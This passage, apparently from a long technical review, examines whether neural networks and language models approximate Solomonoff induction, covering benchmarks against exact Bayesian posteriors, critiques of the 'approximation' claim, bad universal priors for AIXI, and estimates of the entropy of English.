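| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

A gap of 30 points is large. It generally shrinks with more data, though for a deeper network on MNIST it grew from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 examples. The volume of weight space therefore explains part of why networks generalize, and gradient descent also contributes. The comparison is limited, however, because a typical random fit is a single network, while a Bayesian mixture averages the predictions of all the networks that fit, which usually works better.

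Gradient descent can also do much worse than a search over short rules. Suppose each input has 20 bits, and its label is 1 when an odd number of three particular bits are ones. There are 1,140 ways to choose three bits, so trying them all on 20 random examples would almost certainly identify the right ones. But any one or two of those bits reveal nothing about the label, so finding them doesn't reduce the error that gradient descent is minimising. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) identifies this lack of simpler intermediate steps as the main obstacle to learning such rules. It also describes work in which transformers' bias towards simplicity was so strong that they failed to learn from some noisy datasets.

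### Programs that a transformer can run

A network's prior can favor only programs the network can run. Goldblum and colleagues note that a transformer's limited computation per input rules out many short but slow algorithms. The transformer may still be able to compute the same result if there is a faster method. For example, a two-state automaton takes 1,024 steps to find the parity of 1,024 bits, but combining the bits in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on, takes only ten rounds.

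Young and Witbrock (2024), in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, proposed that transformers approximate Solomonoff induction better than any other existing predictor. They also listed evidence against it, including transformers' limited memory and precision. Since transformers can learn shortcuts for finite automata, they suggested that a mixture over automata may describe transformers better than a mixture over all programs.

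Written-out reasoning removes the fixed limit on computation. Each token the model writes gives it another pass through its layers, and it can use its earlier tokens as memory. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) reports that researchers have proved a transformer can run any program this way, even if its weights have fixed precision. Applying the same layers in a loop has the same effect if the memory can grow.

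Goldblum and colleagues object that a real transformer has a finite context window. If the model can read and write external memory, such as files, the available storage limits it instead, much as it limits an ordinary computer. But a prediction made in a single pass, without written reasoning, is still limited by the context window.

Being able to run every program does not make short ones more likely. Musat found a connection between length and the size of the weights in looped transformers. Take the smallest total size of the weights that lets such a network compute a function $f$, in units of the smallest nonzero weight allowed. As $K(f)$ grows, the ratio of this total to

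$$\frac{K(f)}{\log_2K(f)}$$

approaches one. For a complexity of a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000. The logarithm appears because the position of each nonzero weight also carries information. Many training methods include weight decay, which shrinks the weights, so this theorem suggests one way in which ordinary training could favor short programs.

However, the theorem concerns the smallest weights that would work, which gradient descent may not find. It also does not imply that random weights give a universal prior. Musat considers ever larger looped networks with independently drawn weights. If the expected number of nonzero weights grows without limit, networks with small total weight almost never occur. If it stays finite, almost all networks print nothing. Whether the networks with large weights could still give a useful prior over programs remains open.

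## Do language models predict like a mixture over programs?

Networks trained on sequences from a known prior can come very close to the exact Bayesian mixture, but nobody can write down the prior behind a language model's training text. In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, Wan and Mei (2025) nevertheless argue that training a language model approximates the universal prior and that the model's next-token predictions approximate Solomonoff induction. Other researchers have since compared real models' predictions with exact mixtures over small sets of programs and found large differences. Both the proof and the measurements show less than the papers' titles suggest.

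### Turning a model into a set of programs

Wan and Mei's proof turns a trained model into a family of programs for the reference machine. For a text $x$, each program contains:

- the model's weights and the code that runs it
- the number of tokens in $x$
- $x$ itself, compressed by arithmetic coding with the model's predictions
- a random seed.

The program decompresses $x$ and then uses the seed to sample a continuation. Each seed gives a different program, and all of them print $x$ first, so they belong in the sum that defines $M(x)$. Their total weight, $\overline M(x)$, is a computable substitute for the universal prior. It can't exceed $M(x)$, which also includes every other program that prints $x$.

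Wan and Mei then build the weights into the reference machine, so that programs no longer need to include them. They write the remaining parts in a code that marks where each part ends. Suppose a model compresses a 1,000-token text to 3,000 bits. The token count takes about 20 more bits and the length of the compressed text about 23, so the program with the first seed is about 3,043 bits long. If the model gives the next token a probability of 1/8, the compressed text grows by 3 bits and the other parts hardly change, so the surrogate also gives that token a probability of about 1/8.

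The surrogate predicts what the model predicts, but this would be true for any predictor. If we applied the same construction to a predictor that always answers one half, the surrogate would also answer one half, even after a million zeros, when the universal prior would be almost certain of another zero. To conclude that a model approximates Solomonoff induction, we also need $\overline M(x)$ to be close to $M(x)$, or at least to give similar ratios.

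Wan and Mei argue that the surrogate gets closer to the universal prior as training lowers the loss, because the surrogate increases as the compressed texts get shorter. But the surrogate is only a lower bound, and it can rise without getting anywhere near the universal prior. If secure pseudorandom generators exist, a short program can print a million bits that no fast model can compress, and on those bits the surrogate stays below the universal prior by a factor of almost $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$. According to *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, a later version of Wan and Mei's paper explicitly assumes that $M$ and $\overline M$ are close. It is right to present this as an assumption, but it amounts to assuming most of what the title of Wan and Mei's paper claims.

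Building the weights into the machine also leaves their size out of the programs' length. A model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each takes 112 billion bits, and translating programs to an ordinary machine could add that much to their length. Training also changes the weights, so the reference machine and the universal prior that the surrogate is meant to approximate change at each training step.

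### The few-shot experiment

Wan and Mei also derive a recommendation for choosing prompt examples from Solomonoff's convergence theorem. They suggest picking examples for which the model gives the correct label a low probability, since these should correct its predictions fastest. They tested this on three classification tasks, building each prompt by repeatedly adding the example on which the model did worst. For comparison, they built prompts from the examples on which it did best. The table gives accuracy with high-confidence examples, then with low-confidence ones.

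| Model | Spam messages | Emotions | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 76.6% → 90.1% | 55.2% → 56.0% | 71.4% → 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 92.7% → 94.6% | 57.6% → 57.7% | 77.1% → 80.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 64.9% → 73.2% | 36.4% → 41.9% | 46.0% → 47.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 85.2% → 85.6% | 53.0% → 53.2% | 74.5% → 76.9% |

Low-confidence examples outperformed high-confidence ones in all twelve comparisons, although several margins are tiny. Neither kind was compared with randomly chosen examples, so the high-confidence prompts may simply have been bad ones. The result is also only loosely linked to the theory, because the convergence theorem does not establish which examples reduce the error fastest, and the advice to study what one gets wrong can be justified without a universal prior.

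### Testing a model against its own continuations

One test of Bayesian prediction doesn't require knowing the prior. If a Bayesian believes that the order of the observations carries no information, as with tosses of one coin, then adding data sampled from their own prediction should not, on average, change that prediction. This is called the martingale property. For example, after six heads in eight tosses, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 0.70. If we sample another toss from that prediction and add it to the data, the probability becomes 8/11 after heads and 7/11 after tails. The average, $0.7\times8/11+0.3\times7/11$, is again 0.70.

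In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024), Falck and colleagues let language models extend a dataset with their own samples and checked whether the predictions drifted. In an experiment about a fictional disease, they started with 100 observations and generated 80 continuations of 50 observations each. They compared the results with the range that a Bayesian model would produce by chance. They found results outside that range and concluded that in-context learning in the models of the time was not Bayesian.

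However, this test is the wrong one for a mixture over programs. After 01010101, Solomonoff induction predicts a 0 and then a 1, so its predictions for the next two positions should differ. A violation shows that a model doesn't treat the data as exchangeable, but a mixture over programs wouldn't either. Testing for such a mixture requires sequences generated by programs and a posterior to compare the model's predictions with.

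### An exact posterior over 86 million programs

Luan Ozelim and Hector Zenil provided both in August 2026, in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*. Their benchmark, F-ICL, uses a machine called F with five instructions, which move left or right along a tape of bits, flip the current bit, and open or close a loop. The input starts on the tape, and the output is the stretch of tape the program visited. For example, `+>+` flips the first two bits, turning 01 into 10.

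They ran all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions, each for at most 1,024 steps, and gave shorter programs more weight. An extra bit in each program removes the machine's bias toward zeros. Because they had a complete list of what every program does, they could compute the exact posterior for this prior by adding up the weights of the programs that fit the examples. Grau-Moya and colleagues had only a loose bound on the ideal loss.

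The models performed two kinds of task. In induction tasks, they received up to eight input-output pairs from a hidden program and had to give its output for a new input. In continuation tasks, they received the beginning of an output and had to predict whether a 0, a 1 or the end came next. The tests covered 105 configurations, with the same model counted separately each time it was compressed or served differently. Only 81 of these, covering 46 distinct models, returned the token probabilities needed to compare distributions.

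The comparison uses Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that runs from 0 to 1 bit. Ozelim and Zenil convert it to a score that is 1 for the exact posterior, 0 for the worst possible predictor, and 0.5 for one that outputs 0, 1 or "end" at random.

| Predictor | Score | Correct answers after eight examples |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 1 | 100% |
| Fixed table of average output frequencies | 0.60 | |
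| gpt-oss-20b, the highest-scoring model | 0.51 | 32% |
| Random keystrokes | 0.50 | |
| KT estimator using the previous bit | 0.45 | |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 0.43 | 92% |
| KT estimator using frequencies only | 0.41 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.33 | 86% |

Forty-five of the 46 models scored below random keystrokes, including models that answered most questions correctly. Accuracy and the score were unrelated across the panel. Among the 32 models with known sizes, from 0.8 to 675 billion parameters, accuracy rose with size (rank correlation 0.39), but the score showed no clear trend (0.10, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.26 to 0.43). In two model families with versions from before and after instruction tuning, the tuned versions scored lower.

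The models also learned more slowly than the posterior, which gave the right answer 98 per cent of the time after four examples. The average model reached 62 per cent after eight. For 69 of the 81 configurations, the first example moved the models' predictions farther from the posterior. By the eighth example, 70 per cent of the models' wrong answers were exact copies of an output in the prompt.

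The models often lost correct answers, about one for every two they gained. A Bayesian can also lose a correct answer. Suppose three programs have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the third is the true one, and only the first and third give the correct answer. That answer starts with a probability of 0.7. If an example eliminates the first program, the probability drops to 0.4, and the Bayesian switches to the wrong answer until another example eliminates the second program. The exact posterior lost one answer for every nine it gained and recovered all of them by the eighth example, whereas the models ended with wrong answers to 24 per cent of the tasks they had solved at some point. This is a real weakness, but it doesn't by itself rule out every prior.

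### What the score measures

A model can score below 0.5 without predicting worse than random typing. Ozelim and Zenil selected continuation tasks to cover a range of lengths and complexities, so long and complicated outputs are much more common in the benchmark than under the prior. The exact posterior is optimal for programs drawn from its prior, but on these tasks it loses 2.65 bits per symbol, compared with 1.59 for random typing. Of the 80 configurations, 39 predicted the actual symbols better than the posterior did.

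The "end" symbol, which marks where the output stops, accounts for 89 per cent of the divergence on continuation tasks. Every output in the benchmark has at least three bits, but the posterior isn't conditioned on this minimum and often predicts an earlier end. The models make a different mistake. The median model gives "end" a probability of 0.44 before the first bit, where it is impossible. This may come from the way chat models learn to end their replies.

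Without the "end" symbol, 69 of 80 configurations are still farther from the posterior than random keystrokes are, with an average distance of 0.121 bits against 0.057. The main result therefore holds, but the effect is about a third of its original size. The models' overall ranking is only weakly correlated (0.18) with their ranking when only the bits count, so the findings about size and instruction tuning are about guessing where outputs end. They don't show that larger models are no closer to a mixture over programs.

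The prompt specified that a fixed program had produced the data, but not the machine, the weights, the limits on length and time, or how the tasks were selected. A model might reasonably interpret "program" as a Python program. Its distance from the posterior therefore combines the effects of a different prior over programs and errors in updating on the evidence. In four of five models, just marking the end of the output with an x instead of a full stop also changed the divergence by up to 0.24 bits, about as much as the models differ from each other.

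Ozelim and Zenil try to use the regret bound to avoid depending on the choice of prior. Any mixture that gives the true program some positive weight can lose only a limited number of bits on its output, and 86.7 per cent of the models' runs had already lost more than 10 bits. But 10 bits is a low limit, since random keystrokes lose more than that on any output of six bits or more, and a 13-instruction program takes 38 bits to specify on this machine. When only the bits count, the share of runs that lost more than 10 bits falls to 26.1 per cent, and the losses shrink along the sequence, as they would for a mixture. The outputs are at most eight bits long, which is too short to show whether the total loss would keep growing.

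The best models may also be missing from the comparison. Anthropic doesn't provide token probabilities for its models, and OpenAI provides them for its recent models only when written reasoning is switched off. Claude Fable 5 correctly answered 99 per cent of the eight-example questions it answered (a safety filter blocked some of the others), but it could not be scored without token probabilities. The results therefore describe only predictions made without written reasoning.

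### Falling behind a simple code

Zenil and colleagues (2026) tested the regret bound more directly, using sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. They started with a mixture over 177,591 simple generators, such as repeating patterns and rules that compute each digit from the previous two. They then added the KT estimator, which learns only how often each digit occurs, and gave it a weight of 0.10. This weight guarantees that the combined mixture's total loss exceeds the KT estimator's by at most $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits, on any sequence.

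All 26 model checkpoints they tested exceeded this allowance within 24 digits. On each checkpoint's worst sequence, the best checkpoint fell 4.5 bits behind the KT estimator, the median 36.5 bits and the worst 128 bits. Of the six checkpoints the researchers followed to 256 digits, three settled at a roughly constant 7 to 13 bits behind, and the other three kept falling further behind.

The 3.32-bit figure depends only on the chosen weight of 0.10. Under a universal prior, the KT estimator's weight would depend on the length of its program, which could easily be more than 13 bits. On this measure, the three checkpoints that settled therefore behaved as a mixture over programs might. Even a gap of 36.5 bits over 24 digits is within what the theory allows for a 40-bit program.

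A comparison with plain guessing is harder to explain away. Giving each of the three digits a probability of one third produces a loss of 38 bits over 24 digits. The KT estimator's loss is at least 5.6 bits on any such sequence, so a checkpoint whose loss is 128 bits higher than KT's has a loss of at least 133 bits, or 95 more than plain guessing. A mixture could have a loss this high only if it gave plain guessing a weight below $2^{-95}$, which would be very strange for a prior that favors short programs. For the median checkpoint, the same calculation gives an excess over plain guessing of only about 4 bits.

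The models in these tests could also have continued with letters or other symbols, and one checkpoint put up to 83 per cent of its probability on them. Zenil and colleagues discarded that probability and rescaled the probabilities of the three digits to add up to one. Rescaling can only raise the probability of the digit that came next, so it makes the models look better. It cannot explain the shortfalls, but it may help explain why three checkpoints settled, since those three put the most probability on other symbols.

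Two other results in the paper are less informative. In 80 of 91 cases, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the model was some mixture over the 177,591 generators. The universal prior would also fail this test, because it gives some probability to sequences that none of these generators can print. The paper also measures how closely each model's losses followed program length. Larger models appeared to do better in one family and worse in another, but putting spaces between the digits changed both results.

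### The researchers' own alternative

Zenil helped develop the Coding Theorem Method. Zenil and colleagues present this kind of explicit program search as a way beyond likelihood training. In their supporting experiment, several predictors were given the first 16 bits of a sequence and had to predict the next 64. A small transformer trained on those 16 bits got 54 per cent right and CTW did no better, while a mixture that gave equal weight to every matching rule got 75 per cent. But the mixture drew on a list of 11,250 rules that included the right one, and the transformer had no such list. Weighting the rules by program length, as Solomonoff would, reduced the mixture's accuracy to 65 per cent.

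The researchers' stake in the outcome is a reason to read the headlines with care, though much of the evidence against the strongest readings comes from their own published controls. They are also right that minimizing log loss does not by itself favor short programs. Any such preference has to come from the data, the architecture or the training method.

### What a fairer test would disclose

Ozelim and Zenil propose a follow-up with three versions of the prompt. The first would keep the present wording. The second would describe the machine, the prior and the limits on programs, and the third would also explain how the tasks were selected. If the models' predictions moved closer to the posterior as the prompt disclosed more, part of the original gap must have come from a different definition of a program. Any gap left under full disclosure would be better evidence that the models cannot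 do the calculation.

The scoring needs changes beyond disclosure. Some tasks should be sampled directly from the prior, so that the posterior is also the best predictor of the answers, and the sequences should be long enough to show whether regret levels off. The benchmark also needs an example of success, because no predictor built without access to the exact posteriors has yet scored clearly above random keystrokes. Training a network on the output of random F programs would show whether a high score is possible in practice.

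Current models would also need to reason before answering, since they can't be expected to weigh 86 million programs in a single pass. But a model that can run code might enumerate the programs and report the exact posterior. That would show that it can compute a mixture on request, but not whether its ordinary predictions work like one.

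## Does it mean anything to say that a predictor approximates Solomonoff induction?

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, call context tree weighting a practical approximation of the universal prior, and say that even Lempel-Ziv compressors approximate Kolmogorov complexity. Wan and Mei apply the word "approximation" to language models. These programs have so little in common that the word may not exclude any predictor.

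### The case for a gold standard

Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that the universal prior can serve as a "gold standard" even though nobody can compute it. Rathmanner and Hutter defend this by pointing to other ideals that are out of reach in practice. Searching a chess game to its end would give perfect play, but the search is far too large, so chess programs look a limited distance ahead and estimate the rest. Deep Blue beat the world champion that way in 1997. Chemists replace quantum electrodynamics, which in principle covers all of chemistry, with methods that need less computation. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that, for practical purposes, it hardly matters whether an ideal is incomputable or merely infeasible.

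On this view, Solomonoff induction is the target, and more resources bring a predictor closer to it. Solomonoff describes a set of resource-bounded approximations "of increasing power". The truncated universal prior fits this description well, since raising its limits only adds programs.

The comparison with chess is weaker than it looks, though. The rules of chess fix one correct value for each position, whereas the universal prior depends on the choice of reference machine. We can also rank chess programs by playing them against each other, without knowing what perfect play would be, and we can rank predictors by log loss without knowing the ideal predictions. The ideal is useful only if it adds something to that ranking.

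### How a coin-flipper qualifies

Sterkenburg objects that the description "approximates Solomonoff induction" fits every computable predictor. For any such predictor, one can choose finite limits and design a universal machine that emulates only that predictor within those limits. The predictor then counts as an approximation under that choice of machine and limits.

Here is one way to do it for a predictor that always answers one half. Let $U$ be an ordinary universal machine. A new machine $V$ reads the first bit of its program and then does one of two things:

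- After a 0, it copies the rest of the program to the output.
- After a 1, it skips the next 1,000 bits and runs whatever follows as a program for $U$.

$V$ can run everything that $U$ can, so it is universal. Its truncated prior here allows programs of at most 1,000 bits and enough time to copy them. A program that starts with 1 ends before it reaches any instructions for $U$, so only the copying programs contribute. A string $x$ of $n$ bits comes from the program $0x$, which has weight $2^{-(n+1)}$. All strings of the same length therefore have equal weight, and the normalised prediction is one half for each of the first 999 bits. If $V$ skipped a trillion bits instead of 1,000, the same argument would cover far longer programs and strings.

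The exact universal prior of $V$ is perfectly respectable. The skipped bits can take any values, and all these versions together give $U$'s programs half of the total weight:

$$M_V(x)=\tfrac12\,2^{-n}+\tfrac12\,M_U(x).$$

The total log loss of $M_V$ therefore never exceeds that of $M_U$ by more than one bit. If a 20-bit program for $U$ prints zeros forever, $M_V$ loses at most 21 bits on 999 zeros, while its "approximation" loses 999. Yet the approximation does converge to $M_V$ as the limits are raised, and the gold-standard argument requires only that convergence.

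The same construction works for CTW or a language model, to any desired accuracy, if programs that begin with 0 run an arithmetic decoder with that predictor's probabilities instead of copying.

Sterkenburg concludes that it is meaningless to describe machine learning as progress towards Solomonoff induction, because any state of the field would fit that description. He also thinks the advice to approximate Solomonoff induction is very weak, because it amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible and doesn't help anyone choose between two approximations. He has the same complaint about Mingard and colleagues' simplicity-biased networks. He thinks the bias is worth studying, but that calling it a proxy for the universal prior explains nothing further.

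The construction depends on choosing the machine after the predictor. If we fix an ordinary machine first, the coin-flipper no longer qualifies as an approximation. CTW and language models don't qualify either, at least in this sense, because neither is a truncated prior of a machine that anyone chose in advance. For them, "approximates" would have to mean that their predictions or losses are close to the ideal's, which has to be measured.

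### Neth's dilemma

Which hypotheses count as simple depends on the choice of machine, and this is a version of an old problem. The philosopher Nelson Goodman defined "grue" to mean green if already observed and blue otherwise. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, and "green" is simpler than "grue" only in a language that treats "green" as basic. In most programming languages, the shortest program that prints ten zeros followed by endless ones is longer than the shortest one that prints endless zeros, but one can design a universal machine for which the reverse is true. After ten zeros, that machine's universal prior may well predict a 1.

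Defenders usually reply that such differences matter less and less as data accumulate. Any two exact universal priors dominate each other up to a constant factor, so they agree on which events have probability zero. A theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins then implies that their predictions about the entire future almost surely converge. Another objection is that nobody can compute these priors, and defenders reply that we can approximate them.

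Neth argues that one cannot give both replies. Putnam's diagonal argument shows that every computable predictor gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Another approximation may give that sequence a positive probability, and then the convergence theorem doesn't apply. A result of Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart implies that the second predictor must also give some probability to *polarization*, in which the same evidence drives the two predictors towards maximal disagreement. This can happen even if everyone accepts the same reference machine, because there are different ways to approximate the same prior.

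Neth objects to accepting only approximations that agree on what is impossible, because they would all have to rule out the same computable sequences in advance, which is the kind of assumption Solomonoff induction was meant to avoid. Neth also doubts that a physical agent can have an incomputable prior, which challenges the view that a reasoner's real probabilities are the exact ones and the computer merely estimates them.

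The dilemma seems sound as an argument about limits. It is less troubling for someone choosing between two particular predictors, since averaging the probabilities they assign to whole sequences gives a total log loss at most one bit higher than that of the better one. The convergence reply was also never very strong in the short run. Convergence doesn't limit how much two exact priors may disagree about the next million bits, and on some incomputable sequences they never converge.

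### Universal priors that ruin an agent

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how to build the dogmatic prior mentioned earlier, which keeps AIXI to an arbitrary routine. Let $\xi$ be an ordinary universal mixture over environments, with rewards between 0 and 1, and let $\pi$ be any computable policy. Let $\nu$ be an environment that behaves as $\xi$ predicts while the agent follows $\pi$, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. The new prior is

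$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

This is still a universal mixture, because every environment keeps some weight. As long as the agent follows $\pi$, both parts predict the same percepts, so nothing it observes can change their relative odds. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the agent is 99 per cent sure that departing from $\pi$ means zero reward forever. Departing then has an expected value of at most 0.0099 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the agent will stay with $\pi$ as long as the expected value of $\pi$ under the ordinary mixture is above 0.01.

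Suppose the task is to predict bits and $\pi$ gets only every third one right. AIXI with this prior will do worse than random guessing for as long as it runs, unless it maximizes only the next reward. A predictor that adopted $\xi'$ would perform almost as well as before, because the ordinary mixture still has a weight of 0.005, which limits the extra loss to about 7.6 bits.

Another of their constructions, the indifference prior, scrambles the agent's actions with random bits before the environment receives them. If the scrambling lasts for the agent's entire lifetime, every policy is optimal. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior" that prevents AIXItl from taking any action.

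These results also undermine Shane Legg and Hutter's proposed measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's reward over all computable environments using universal weights. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the test uses AIXI's own prior, but with a badly chosen prior it can score close to the minimum on a test that uses a different one. Under some universal priors, doing nothing is almost the most intelligent policy. "Approximates AIXI" is therefore even less informative than "approximates Solomonoff induction" unless the universal machine is specified.

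Extra exploration can help. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws an environment at random from its posterior and acts for a while as if it were the real one. But Leike and Hutter warn that a single agent with a guarantee for every machine has to take exploratory actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

### Natural machines

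The obvious objection to all these constructions is that nobody would use such machines. Rathmanner and Hutter propose calling a machine natural if it has a short interpreter on an agreed reference machine. They concede that this is circular, since there is no agreed reference machine.

The test may also be too lenient for agents. Leike and Hutter calculate that running the ordinary machine on the dogmatic one with $\varepsilon=0.01$ takes only 7 extra bits. Running the dogmatic machine on the ordinary one takes little more than a description of the ordinary machine and of the policy, and a policy such as "do nothing" has a very short description. Leike and Hutter also report that Markus Müller tried to rank machines by the lengths of the interpreters they need to run one another, but failed because the required stationary distribution does not exist.

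Other proposals choose the reference machine differently. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) considers using the physical universe as the machine and measuring a message's complexity by the volume of the smallest device that can compute it. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) instead proposes a convention in which everyone adopts the same minimal machine and puts their favorite languages and background knowledge into a separate input, whose influence then appears explicitly in the error bounds. This seems the most useful version of the reply because it reveals choices that would otherwise be hidden, though it does not show that the agreed machine suits the data.

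Another option is not to choose a particular universal machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) counts as predictions only results that hold for every universal machine, for example that after enough 1s another 1 becomes almost certain. This approach loses no universality, but how many 1s are enough depends on the machine, so the theory makes no prediction from any particular finite set of observations.

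### Learned priors, finite bounds and short strings

Rathmanner and Hutter have a second remedy, which is to put everything already known in front of the new data. The combined sequence is long, so the machine should matter less. They support this with a bound on future errors. After $n$ symbols $x$, the total expected error still to come is at most

$$\big(K(\mu\mid x)+K(n)\big)\ln2$$

plus a constant, where $K(\mu\mid x)$ is the length of the shortest program for the source $\mu$ when the program can read $x$. (The error here is the squared Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two predictions are.) If a sequence repeats one image with a complexity of a million bits, the bound is enormous at first and small after a single copy.

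This helps if the machine was chosen before the data were seen. Someone who already has the data can design a machine whose prior predicts that everything will change tomorrow, and no amount of past evidence counts against that prediction. Solomonoff wrote that good prediction usually requires a different universal distribution for each problem domain. An exact prior remains universal when tailored this way, but a trained network is not universal to begin with. By Li and Teng's theorem, the bound on the network's error can grow exponentially with the length of the program needed to translate between machines.

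Finite error bounds avoid the problem with limits. The regret bound for a computable mixture holds on every sequence, so it doesn't depend on convergence or on agreement with other predictors. This is a good answer to Neth, but it gives up universality, because the bound compares the mixture only with the sources it includes. The claim also no longer needs Solomonoff induction, since one can prove CTW's bound, for instance, without the universal prior.

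On strings of up to 12 bits, complexities estimated from small Turing machines correlated strongly with description lengths on a quite different machine. But a strong correlation still allows sizable differences between the machines on individual strings, and a difference of 3 bits changes the odds by a factor of eight. *Universal Induction with Varying Sets of Combinators* (2013) concludes that the machine matters even for induction restricted to programs of low complexity. Relying on short strings also gives up universality, since they are only a tiny part of what programs can print.

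### What a testable claim has to name

A claim that a predictor approximates Solomonoff induction rules something out only if it specifies a reference machine before anyone has seen how the predictor performs. It must also specify limits on program length and running time, so that someone can compute the ideal it refers to. Without those limits, running programs gives only lower bounds on $M(x)$, and hence upper bounds on the ideal's loss. These bounds can show that a predictor is, for example, at least 50 bits behind $M$, but not that it is close to $M$.

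A claim that a predictor approximates Solomonoff induction must also specify a data distribution, because on fair coin flips no predictor does better on average than one that always assigns probability one half to heads. An experimenter who knows the source can use its entropy to bound how far the predictor trails Solomonoff induction. Suppose sequences from the source have an entropy of 1,000 bits and a predictor's log loss averages 1,050 bits. No predictor can average less than 1,000, so on that source this one is on average at most 50 bits behind the universal prior, whichever universal machine defines it.

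Finally, the claim must report the measured regret. Most of the evidence so far lacks at least one of these items. Grau-Moya and colleagues named a machine, limits and a data distribution for their BrainPhoque networks, but had only a loose bound on the ideal predictor's loss. Ozelim and Zenil computed an exact posterior, but tested language models on tasks not drawn from its prior. A complete claim might read: "On outputs of random F programs with at most 13 instructions and 1,024 steps, drawn from the benchmark's own prior, this network loses 0.02 bits per symbol more than the exact posterior." The same claim would almost certainly be false of a coin-flipper.

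## Does the distance to the ideal leave room for much better prediction?

A predictor can fall well short of Solomonoff induction and still have little to gain, if nearly all of its loss is unavoidable. Let $L_n(\rho)$ be the expected total log loss of a predictor $\rho$ on $n$ tokens from a source $\mu$, and let $H_n$ be the expected loss of someone who knows the source. Then

$$L_n(\rho)=\underbrace{H_n}_{\text{entropy}}+\underbrace{L_n(M)-H_n}_{\text{learning cost}}+\underbrace{L_n(\rho)-L_n(M)}_{\text{headroom}}.$$

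Over a long sequence, the entropy is about $n$ times the source's entropy rate. The learning cost is what the ideal predictor pays for not knowing the source in advance, and the regret bound limits it to $K(\mu)$ bits in total. Better prediction from the same data can reduce only the headroom. (For a predictor with the source already built in, the headroom can be negative, though never below $-K(\mu)$.)

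Suppose a predictor averages 0.1 bits per token above the entropy rate over $10^{13}$ tokens, for a total excess of $10^{12}$ bits. If the source has a complexity of $10^{10}$ bits, an ideal learner's excess is at most $10^{10}$ bits, or 0.001 bits per token, so it would avoid at least 99 per cent of the predictor's excess. If the source has a complexity of $10^{12}$ bits, the ideal learner's excess might be as large as the predictor's, so the bound doesn't guarantee any room for improvement.

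The answer therefore depends on the entropy rate and on $K$. For a predictor that averages 3 bits per token over $10^{13}$ tokens, the headroom per token lies in these ranges:

| Entropy rate (bits per token) | Headroom if $K=10^{10}$ | Headroom if $K=10^{12}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2.99 | 0.009 to 0.01 | 0 to 0.01 |
| 2.9 | 0.099 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.999 to 1 | 0.9 to 1 |

Nobody knows $K$ for human text, and $10^{10}$ bits, or 1.25 gigabytes, may be far too low an estimate. If text repeatedly refers to a billion people, places and products, each with 1,000 bits of facts that can't be derived from any theory, those facts alone come to $10^{12}$ bits. Even an ideal learner has to read them before it can predict them.

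The two unknowns, $K$ and the entropy, also depend on each other. Counting a town's population as part of the source makes $K$ larger, while treating the number as chance makes the entropy higher. "The entropy rate of English" therefore depends on this choice, but the ideal predictor's loss doesn't, because the predictor does at least as well as the best compromise between the two.

We can show that there is some room for better prediction because the universal prior includes every trained network as one of its sources. Qiu and colleagues reported codes of about one bit per weight for language models, so a network with $10^{11}$ weights would take about $10^{11}$ bits to describe. Over $10^{13}$ tokens, the ideal predictor's average loss is therefore at most about 0.01 bits per token higher than the finished network's would be on the same text. The real network predicted badly early in training.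 If its average loss over the whole run was 0.1 bits per token above its final loss, the ideal predictor's average would have been at least about 0.09 bits lower than the real network's. This gap shows room to learn faster from the same data, but not that the final loss could be lower.

### Estimates of the entropy of English

In 1951 Claude Shannon asked people to guess the next letter of a text. From their guesses he estimated the entropy of English at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, given the previous 100 letters. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each character would take $\log_2 27$, or about 4.76 bits.

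*A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) lists several later estimates, and *Entropy estimation of symbol sequences* adds two of its own, extrapolated to texts of unlimited length. To get an estimate from a language model, one divides the average number of bits per token by the average number of characters per token, as *LLMZip* (2023) explains. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) cites a result of this kind for Wikipedia. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) measured a loss of 3.69 bits per token on 925 Reddit stories with a 70-billion-parameter model. At their figure of three to four characters per token, this is 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character.

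| Text | Method | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| English prose (Shannon) | guessing | 0.6 to 1.3 |
| English prose (Cover and King) | betting on the next letter | 1.25 to 1.35 |
| English prose (Teahan and Cleary) | compression | 1.46 |
| A million characters by one author (Kontoyiannis) | string matching | 1.77 |
| Shakespeare | extrapolation | about 1.7 |
| LOB corpus of British English | extrapolation | about 1.25 |
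| Wikipedia (2021) | language model | 0.99 |
| Reddit stories (2026) | language model | 0.9 to 1.2 |

The texts differ, so these figures don't form a trend. More importantly, a compressor or language model gives only an upper bound on the entropy, and later ones have beaten the Wikipedia figure. The best compressor in the Wikipedia ranking needs about 0.78 bits per byte for a larger extract, including the decompressor. No experiment has established a firm lower bound. Shannon's 0.6 is one only if people always guess letters in the best possible order.

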